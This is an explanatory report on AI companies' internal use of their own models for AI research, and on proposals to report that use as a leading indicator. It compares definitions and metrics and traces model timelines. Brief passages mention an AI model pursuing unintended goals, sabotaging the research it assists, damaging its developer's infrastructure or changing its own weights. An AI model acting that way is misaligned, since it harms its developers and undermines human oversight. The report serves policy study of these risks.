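# Reporting AI companies' internal use of their own models as an early warning of rapid capability gains

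## What internal deployment is and why release-based reporting misses it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. They also use the models themselves, largely for tasks that help build the next model, such as writing code, generating training data, testing other models and looking for faults in training runs. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is also on sale. When that work is AI research and development, it is usually called AI research automation. The term applies when an engineer has a model write one function, and it would also apply if a company's models chose which experiments to run.

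Several researchers and policy groups want AI companies to report how heavily they use their own models internally. They reason that if AI begins to speed up AI research, the effect will appear first inside the companies. At present, outsiders depend mostly on release-based reporting, which is what companies disclose when they launch a model publicly. This is usually a system card, a long technical document that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. But the company may have started using the model internally weeks before publishing the system card, and some models are never released.

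### One model from training to launch

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes a good case to follow, because the company later published most of the dates.

The public did not know about the model while it was in training, but Anthropic's staff already suspected that it would be unusually strong. According to the model's system card, early indications worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026.

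Outsiders learned of the model thirty days later, by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company then confirmed that the model existed, called it "a step change" and said that early-access customers were trying it. The news coverage included the draft's claim of "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but nothing about what Anthropic's own staff were doing with the new model.

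That came with the announcement on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Outsiders learned from the system card about the February date, the review, and Anthropic's view of whether AI was speeding up its research. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to other causes, a conclusion it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". Even then, only a limited number of partners could use the model, for defensive cybersecurity. General customers had to wait for a successor, which Anthropic released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with additional safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with some of those safeguards lifted.

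Anthropic was free to choose how long to wait before publishing the system card, which is a problem even though the wait was only six weeks and the card was informative. The company's safety policy requires it to discuss publicly how a "significantly more capable" model changes its risk assessment if it releases the model, but not if it holds the model back.

Anthropic had such a model by August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks in which a model acts over many steps without a person guiding each one), and Anthropic had no plans to release it. This may be routine, since the company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions that it does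 not mean to sell. But a model that isn't launched gets no launch document, and outsiders know of Model 2 only because Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports on all its models. Those reports lag too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that the August edition stopped at 15 July, which would have seemed recent enough a year earlier.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had predicted something like Model 2 in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They expected companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems internal, possibly for the systems' whole working lives, because automating the work of scarce and expensive researchers could be worth more than sales. Model 2 is a real case of an unreleased model, but one model at one company does not establish that trend.

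Release-based reporting has problems beyond delay and non-release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that an external release leads to user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, all without the company's help. Internal use produces none of these. It also provides no obvious time to report, since a company can retrain an internal system and connect it to other tools week by week without ever issuing a version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company publishing a system card at launch can limit itself to how internal models helped make the released one. Research that doesn't contribute to a particular product then goes unreported.

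When OpenAI announced a research milestone in September 2026, it wrote that disclosing specific risks and incidents is not enough, and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress, inside of frontier labs". Some laws now also cover internal use, but the regular summaries that California and New York require are confidential.

### Two definitions

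Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks within the company, even if customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues name AI research itself, machine-learning engineering, the generation of training data, model evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure.

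In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were using both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily, but the exclusive definition counts only Model 2, because a few trusted partners also had access to Mythos 5. Mythos Preview would likewise have stopped being "internally deployed" on the day the first outside customer got access, even though nothing had changed in how Anthropic's engineers worked. The exclusive definition is therefore an odd choice for measuring how much of the research AI is doing.

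The privileged-task definition covers both models but can miss another, the "Model 1" also covered in the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz describes it as broadly similar to the Mythos models and not expected to be widely deployed inside or outside the company. If nobody gives Model 1 research work, the definition excludes it, even though only Anthropic has access to it. The definition also excludes some uses that trouble Kwon and Casper, such as a model with full access to customers' behavioural data that tunes an algorithm to hold their attention. The stakes there may be high, but the work is not AI development.

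Charnock and colleagues reply that a model kept inside a company is very likely to end up doing privileged tasks anyway. They would call models that outsiders cannot use "unreleased models" and study their dangers separately, because outsiders can hardly judge what such models can do or what a thief could do with them. This approach seems right for an early warning, since giving a partner access to Mythos 5 doesn't reduce how much it speeds up Anthropic's research. The exclusive definition still suggests a second thing worth measuring, the internal lead, which is the difference in capability between a company's best model in internal use and its best public model.

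### What AI does at each stage of research

"AI research" covers several kinds of work, and AI is used more in some than in others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages.

Research begins with choosing which ideas deserve computing time, such as techniques that might improve a model or explanations for a strange behaviour. Models can propose and rank these ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. People still do most of the choosing in daily practice, at least at OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that researchers there decide what needs doing and several agents work on bounded parts of it at once.

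AI does much of the work in the second stage, designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases. Chan and colleagues note that AI was generating half of new code at Google by early 2026. Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 now generate data too.

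Then someone has to run the experiments. For a small one this means starting a program, but a large training run has to be spread over many machines and watched for signs of failure, and people step in while it runs, often by rule of thumb. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. In at least one disclosed case, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

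The last stage is analysing the results, which informs the next round of ideas. Models draw the graphs and look for patterns across many runs. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its system could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A task of that length probably involves writing code, running it and analysing the results, so separating the later stages may be getting less useful. The first stage is still distinct, since OpenAI's next target, according to Fortune (2026), is a system that could set its own research questions.

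### Use, uplift and acceleration

Companies publish figures on use, uplift and acceleration, which are easy to confuse. Use is how much work the AI does. Uplift is how much faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. Use can rise sharply while uplift stays modest, and uplift can be large while acceleration is small.

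Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this ratio, OpenAI's best-known number, measures the work that people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It doesn't show that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff, because the agents may be doing some work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

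Charnock and colleagues cite an uplift figure from Anthropic, which found that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. But in August, when it was using stronger models, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga.

These two statements can both be true. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The coding then takes 10 days and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 70 days, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 60 days.

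Acceleration, a faster pace of progress in one period than in another, is an even less direct sign of automation, because capabilities can improve faster for other reasons, such as a larger budget for chips. If Anthropic's account is right, progress ran above trend with Mythos Preview, but AI-accelerated research was not the reason. Someone tracking only the pace of capabilities could easily have misjudged the cause.

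An early warning depends on leading indicators, which change before the thing they are used to predict, as building permits rise before the number of finished houses does. Benchmark scores published with a product are a lagging indicator, because they come out after the research that produced the product. Internal use could be a leading indicator if heavier use tends to come before faster progress.

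### What the companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI has the most definite timetable. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" (quoted by Kwon and Casper). On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal, and Altman repeated the claim at its developer conference later that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). OpenAI itself set the goal, defined "intern" and measured whether it had succeeded. It kept the March 2028 date for the full researcher and described its progress as strong.

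Its main rivals have been vaguer in the statements that Chan and colleagues and Kwon and Casper collect. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which is a forecast and not a commitment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. He gave no date in either remark for automating the rest of the research.

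## The case that internal use gives the earliest warning

Whether internal use can work as a leading indicator depends on an argument with several steps, some much better supported than others. Put together from its advocates' writings, it goes like this:

1. An AI company's best models work inside the company before anyone outside can use them.
2. The most valuable thing the company can do with them there is AI research.
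3. Using them for AI research can bring the next, better model sooner.
4. Public launches reveal all this late, and sometimes never.
5. A report on internal use would therefore give outsiders time that they would otherwise lack.

A company has its best models before it can sell them, and its staff put them to real work in the meantime. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement. OpenAI's staff also had early use of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some of its plans six months early. Those were product plans, so the post is better evidence that staff used Astra early than that Astra sped up research.

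The claim that AI research is the most valuable internal use is partly a prediction, but that use is already large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and usage was growing faster among researchers than on other teams. Anthropic has pledged not to apply a new frontier model to capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it, according to Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström thinks 14 days absurdly short, but the pledge would change nothing if Anthropic normally waited longer than that, so presumably it doesn't. The prediction, which Stix and colleagues share, is that research use will become worth more than selling the model. For now companies can do both, and OpenAI did go on to sell Astra.

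The argument depends most on the claim that using models for research leads to faster progress, which is also the claim with the least agreement. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, but they call their accounts of how it might happen "speculative hypotheses". Someone who doubts the claim can still want the reports, since they would help show whether it is true.

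The argument starts from an observation that launches of particular models revealed things late, and a prediction that future launches will reveal less. For internal use to give the earliest warning, heavier use also has to come before faster progress, and the report has to reach outsiders before the launch.

### How the proposal developed

The proposal began in January 2025 as a complaint about testing. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, pointed out that company safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, concentrated on the period just before a public launch. A powerful AI model can do harm before it is released, unlike a car or a toy, which mainly puts its buyer at risk. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developers never intended and sabotage the research it was meant to assist.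 METR wanted companies to test models before wide internal use and to be more open about models that the public cannot see. It was concerned with these dangers and did not yet ask how much research the models were doing.

Two months later, after the US government invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) advised measuring how far AI had automated research inside the leading developers. It suggested tracking the ratio of a company's research spending on computing power to its spending on labour. The idea is that a company which hands research over to AI will spend relatively more on running AI and relatively less on people. METR called such information "a bellwether for significant increases in the rate of AI R&D", which is the early-warning argument in nearly its present form. It also wanted federal statistical agencies to collect data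 on automation often, because slow statistics would miss a fast change. Companies' participation would be voluntary, encouraged through incentives and requests.

Two publications in April 2025 dealt with what governments would miss. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues argued that companies racing towards human-level AI might come to see silence as an advantage, and proposed that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, worried about "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and government responses fall behind fast-changing capabilities. At the time, the US and UK institutes that test AI models did so only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use. Clymer and colleagues recommended that companies rapidly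 tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk arising from AI-accelerated research.

That recommendation applies only after someone at the company notices a danger. METR's spending ratio could change much earlier, but a government would learn far less from it about what was coming.

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so they decide when outsiders learn about progress. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, quotes a podcast interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, proposes that companies instead "release their highest internal benchmark score at some calendar time cadence", for example every three months. Companies would then no longer choose when to report, and an unchanged score would be evidence that little had happened that quarter, which outsiders cannot infer from silence between launches. Cotra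 does not think benchmark scores are the best evidence and would rather see how productive the companies' own staff have become, but companies already produce the scores.

Quarterly reports can come too late to give early warning. If a model enters internal use at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the next report is 45 days away on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its internal use began, so a quarterly report would have come before the announcement slightly less than half the time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, which would mostly avoid this problem.

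By 2026 the early-warning argument had become explicit. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues wrote that detailed reporting on automation could give governments and the public "a leading indicator of accelerating AI capabilities". Some of the companies that would have to report had started to agree. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a policy blueprint in which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would measure recursive self-improvement (RSI). RSI is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In September OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI".

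OpenAI followed this ten weeks later with a second voluntary report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It includes a section on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. This is close to what Cotra had in mind, except that OpenAI chose the dates of both reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went beyond reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation with required risk assessments, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

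### How long models stay inside the company

The known delays run from three weeks to more than a year, but they do not all measure the same thing.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally and tested its safety for about six months before launching it in 2023. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts the gap at seven months, counting from the end of the model's main training run, and says OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. Stix and colleagues found two more cases. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

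These cases show that the public can be a long way behind the companies. They are weaker evidence of hidden acceleration, because some of the delay was spent on safety work and a speech generator could not have done AI research.

The recent delays for released models are shorter. The usual figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but Delaney and colleagues note that this is only how long METR had access before the launch. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer and give a delay of 42 days. OpenAI ran experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August 2026, mostly to test new safety and security measures. The Rundown AI dates the model's announcement to 3 September, with selected organisations getting it first. So the model existed inside OpenAI at least four weeks before launch, and perhaps more than six.

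### What a delay costs when progress speeds up

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that as progress gets faster, the same gap of a few weeks amounts to a larger gap in capability.

Suppose that models now improve s times as fast as they used to on some index of capability, and that the public gets each model L months after the company starts using it. The best public model is then behind the best internal one by what would have taken s × L months to gain at the old rate. With a three-month delay, the gap equals 3 months of progress at the old rate if the speed hasn't changed, 6 months if it has doubled and 12 months if it has quadrupled.

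The table applies the same formula to the delays above. The entries are months of old-rate progress, and the speeds are illustrative.

| Delay before launch | Old rate (s = 1) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Four times as fast (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (GPT-4) | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 weeks (GPT-5, at least) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

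Advocates of reporting emphasize the change across each row of this table, but critics can point to the change down each column, because faster releases can cancel the whole effect. If progress becomes four times as fast but the delay falls from three months to three weeks, the public ends up 2.8 months behind, slightly less than the 3 months it started with.

Redwood Research argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so their employees no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than everyone else. This is the best reply to the claim that launches reveal progress late, and the delays above support it for the models that companies do release.

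It doesn't help with the models they hold back. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so its L has no upper limit. There may be more such models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and reported a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. These accounts are anonymous and don't measure the difference in capability, but they make it risky to assume that the recent short delays will last.

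Patel expects the delays between internal use and public release to lengthen, mostly for mundane reasons. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model in skills like slide design that don't help with AI research. All of this takes effort away from the next model. Delaney and colleagues add that a company may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because its competitors could use it too. These incentives are plausible, but revenue and rivalry could also push companies to release models sooner, and nobody has shown which incentives will be stronger.

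The formula also assumes that models improve smoothly, when in practice they arrive in jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at the jump to Mythos Preview on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reading off Anthropic's graph, the post puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 points and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, 8 points would have taken six months. So for the six weeks before the announcement, the public may have been some six months of old-rate progress behind, even though the wait was short. (The early version that staff received in February may have scored lower than the final one.)

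Anthropic estimated that the trend became either 1.86 or 4.28 times steeper at that point, depending on where in the series the break is placed. This makes the speeds in the table more plausible than they look, at least for short periods. The faster period may have been very short here, because Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

The same jump shows a problem with relying on reports of use alone. Anthropic did not credit AI with these gains, and its interviews with the people involved suggested that they came from human research. If that is right, a report in early 2026 on how much research AI was doing would have given no warning of the jump. Cotra's calendar of internal scores could have caught it if a reporting date fell within those six weeks. Reporting a company's best internal score is therefore no substitute for reporting its use of AI in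 research, or vice versa.

Reports on use would still be needed even if companies released models instantly. Outsiders who get a model on its first day can test what it does, but they can't see how much of its developer's research it carries out. At OpenAI, the total running time of research agents was below total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August it was about three times as large. The public learned this on 6 September, up to three months after agent running time overtook human working time. That delay is longer than the delay for Astra itself, so a voluntary report can easily come out after the product it was supposed to precede.

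### What else outsiders could watch

Outsiders already have other signs to go on, and the case for new reports is weaker if those signs are good enough.

Hiring is one possible signal, because AI companies may recruit fewer engineers and researchers if AI agents take over their work. METR suggested expanding the US Census Bureau's data on job moves so that they would show rapid automation among research workers. But those data are quarterly, and hiring could also rise during a speed-up, since a company whose researchers have each become more productive has a reason to want more of them. Announcements about hiring are even less reliable. Stix and colleagues mention that the head of Salesforce, a business software company, said it would hire no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made it more productive, but Salesforce is not one of the companies competing to build the most advanced models.

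Nobody can hide data-centre construction, and it starts long before the computers are running. But it shows only how much computing power a company will have, not what the company does with it. In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run the model, and the computing power going to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose share of the same kind of training work rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall. Because the total hardly changed, even an observer with exact measurements of OpenAI's power consumption would probably not have noticed that the company had cut work on its most advanced model by more than half.

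METR's ratio of computing to labour costs adds some of the missing information, but it has a similar weakness, because it rises both when AI takes over research and when a company simply buys more chips.

Most people follow public benchmarks, which track capability directly and let anyone compare results. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so high scores can overstate what a model would do in a company's research, and models eventually reach the top of the scale. Companies also choose which models to release. Mogensen and Stockton describe Cotra's concern about a scenario from *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, the leading company is so far ahead that it can keep its best model secret and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. The public record would then show steady improvement while progress inside the company was speeding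 up.

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by announcing what it has achieved. According to Mills, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and an OpenAI model that was also unreleased helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These results show that the models are strong. But the companies choose which results to show and when, and a proof in number theory is only indirect evidence of how well a model can do AI research.

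Leaks and interviews with staff can come earlier than any of these. The public learned of Mythos Preview from a leaked Anthropic draft 12 days before the announcement. But accidental leaks can't be counted on every quarter, and one employee's alarm is hard to compare with another's a year later.

Forecasters try to combine all these signs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks between 100 and 200 AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records what AI will be able to do in six months, a year and five years, and whether companies will report slower hiring because of it. Cotra thinks this may be the most flexible forecasting tool. But panel members who work outside the companies have to forecast from the public record, and if that record is three months behind, they start from three-month-old information.

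## What companies would be asked to report

Three lists from 2026 set out what AI companies could report about internal use. Chan and colleagues wrote the longest list on automation itself, with 14 metrics in four groups: experiments on models, staff surveys, records of daily research work, and figures about the organisation, such as spending and headcount. Charnock and colleagues wrote 15 questions for companies about what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards they have and who governs their use.

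The third list is in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published in August. The list has five categories: AI capabilities in general, AI capabilities in research, each company's own automation, risk management and incidents, and documents that describe how a model should behave. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish information in the first three categories voluntarily and would keep legal duties for the last two.

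The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the indicators that came out of the workshop and marks which look especially easy to collect and which look especially valuable.

The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Charnock and colleagues mainly want evidence that internal deployments are safe. If companies will answer only four of their questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask about the behaviours a company watches for, its safeguards, its internal lead, and the share of changes to its training pipeline (the code and data that produce new models) that a human expert reviews. A government with those four answers would know a good deal about safeguards but not how much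 of the research was being done by AI.

The table sorts the items that matter most for an early warning by what they reveal. "Partly" means a list includes a similar item.

| Reveals | Item | Chan and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Toner and colleagues | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Computing power for running AI internally | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
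| Extent of automation | Spending on computing versus staff | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Extent of automation | AI-designed versus human-designed experiments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extent of automation | How researchers spend their time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extent of automation | What AI may do without approval | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Extent of automation | Research headcount | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
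| Effect on progress | Compute efficiency | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on progress | Benchmark scores of internal models | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Effect on progress | Internal lead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining human review | Share of AI's work that a person checks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining human review | How long a model runs unsteered | No | Yes | No | No |

### How much of the research AI does

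A company could work out its capital share from its accounts. This is the percentage of its research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Chan and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing, $1 billion on research staff, and nothing else in one year. Its capital share is 75%. If it spends $8 billion on computing and still $1 billion on staff the next year, the share rises to 89%.

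If the company spent the extra $5 billion on AI agents that write code and run experiments, it has automated a lot of research. But it may have spent the money on chips for a larger training run while its researchers worked as before. The capital share is 89% in both cases. Higher chip prices or waste would also raise it.

The capital share can also stay flat while automation grows. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before AI can do all the work, so a company might hire more researchers or pay them more. If staff costs rose to $2.7 billion and computing costs to $8 billion, the capital share would stay at about 75%.

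A percentage also can rise only a little once it is high. If staff costs stayed the same, the company would have to raise its computing budget from $8 billion to $19 billion to move from 89% to 95%. The ratio of computing to labour costs, which METR proposed in 2025, would rise from 8 to 19, and that change is much harder to overlook.

To tell agents from chips, outsiders need to know how companies use their computing power. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide it among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, external deployment and internal inference. Inference means running a trained model, and internal inference includes running the coding and research agents that staff use. In the invented example, internal inference cost $0.3 billion in the first year.

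| | First year | Second year, if agents do more research | Second year, if the company trains a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $3 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Internal inference, as part of that | $0.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Research staff | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Capital share | 75% | 89% | 89% |
| Internal inference as a share of research computing | 10% | 66% | 4% |
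| Internal inference per dollar of staff costs | $0.30 | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The last row is close to a metric that Delaney and colleagues suggest, which compares inference spending on models used for AI research with researchers' salaries. It distinguishes the two cases on its own, so it seems a better choice than the capital share if a company will report only one. OpenAI has already published a figure similar to the ratio's numerator, reporting that its median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day.

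Internal inference can also rise for reasons other than automation. A company that doubles in size will probably run twice as much AI for its staff, even if they work the same way. Chan and colleagues would therefore compare internal inference with the computing power that serves customers, since ordinary growth should raise both. But that comparison can mislead if the company loses customers and lets its agents use the spare chips. A more efficient model can also do the same work with less computing, so the internal share could fall even while agents did more.

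Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from internal inference. During this training, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is technically inference, but nobody is using the model to do research. A company that reclassified this work from "training" to "internal inference" would appear to have suddenly automated a great deal of research.

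Charnock and colleagues ask more narrowly what proportion of inference goes to models that do privileged tasks, averaged over the month before publication. That proportion could stay at 80% while total use grew tenfold, so companies would also need to report the total to show the extent of automation.

Most of the effort in collecting these figures would go into labelling. Companies already track computing power closely, because a large training run needs months of planning and its own reserved hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could label the jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster, and another could sort the logs of internal agents and chats. Outsiders can make only rough, less detailed estimates from what companies spend.

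Inference figures miss some of what agents do. If an agent designs and starts an experiment, most of the computing power may go to the experiment itself, which the company would count under experiments. It would therefore be useful for companies to also report the ratio of computing power used for experiments designed by AI to that used for experiments designed by people. Toner and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues and the Institute for Progress all include this ratio.

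A rise in this ratio would mean that the company trusts AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running. People still mostly control the choice of ideas. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly everything else without speeding up research much, because the work would still be held up until people set its direction. If AI then took over that stage too, progress could speed up dramatically while most metrics barely changed. The ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments is one of the few that would change a lot.

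This figure would be easy to inflate, though, because an agent can launch hundreds of small variations on one person's idea and a company could credit all of them to the agent. Someone would also have to decide who designed an experiment when a researcher wrote two sentences and an agent did the rest. Companies would probably need to record who proposed each job when it starts, which is easy for new jobs, but the information is nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

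Companies could report how their researchers spend their time, a measure that doesn't depend on records of computing use. Chan and colleagues imagine software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories. Some categories would cover traditional research work, such as writing code, reading papers and analysing results, and others would cover work with AI, such as instructing agents, checking their output and working out why they went wrong. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time in each category. A large shift from traditional research work to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation.

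The shift may not last, however. Someone who goes from spending 40% of their time on AI's output to 10% may have stopped using agents or stopped checking them. Those are opposite developments, and only the inference figures would distinguish them. A change in the company's priorities can also alter people's schedules, and the software can't record time spent thinking about a problem on a walk. The metric is moderately expensive because someone has to build the software, although AI tools should make the sorting cheaper. Staff may also dislike being watched.

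A list of permissions would take less effort, because companies that give agents real work must already decide what the agents may do alone and would mainly have to write those decisions down. The list would show what human approval an agent needs for each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model. Charnock and colleagues instead ask which uses a company prohibits, and their examples include changes to a model's own weights (the numbers it learned in training).

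Permissions may give an unusually early signal, since a company would normally allow agents to start large training runs before the agents start many. But managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, and the list of permissions would then show a human check that hardly exists.

Headcount is the weakest early warning of this group. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product, marketing and legal staff. This would take little effort because personnel departments already have the records. Toner and colleagues add that a company might dismiss junior research engineers and hire research scientists instead if it expects AI to take over engineering first. But they point out that AI could sideline employees well before hiring and firing patterns change, so the number of researchers could stay the same during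 the months when a warning would be most useful.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Compute efficiency comes closer than any of these figures to showing whether automation is making AI improve faster. It measures how much less computing power a company needs to reach the same level of performance than it did a year earlier.

Suppose a company needed 100 units of computing last year to train a model that scores 60 on a test, and needs 50 units this year, a 50% reduction. If it needs only 12.5 units next year, a 75% reduction, the pace will have doubled from one halving a year to two. Toner and colleagues describe a version that uses a fixed training loss, a measure of a model's errors during training, instead of a test score. They rate measurements of research progress as especially valuable and especially easy to collect, because some companies have begun to make them.

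Chan and colleagues think the cost could be a little higher, because a precise estimate could require a company to train extra models that it will never use. The company could make a rougher estimate from its existing training runs.

More chips can raise this metric too, because some improvements work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing. A company could therefore make its existing methods more efficient by training larger models. Better data would also raise efficiency, whether people or AI had prepared it.

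The Institute for Progress would have companies break their gains down by source, including early and later training, algorithms, data, and the software that lets a model use tools. This would show whether better algorithms were behind a speed-up, but not whether people or AI had found them, so outsiders would also need the figures on use. Even then, the cause may stay unclear. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of that gain but cited no decisive evidence.

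Benchmark scores are easier to get. Charnock and colleagues would ask for internal models' results on a few public tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests long software tasks. Companies often publish such scores at launch anyway, so the extra work is running the tests on internal models more often. That isn't trivial, because long agentic tests need a lot of computing and careful setup.

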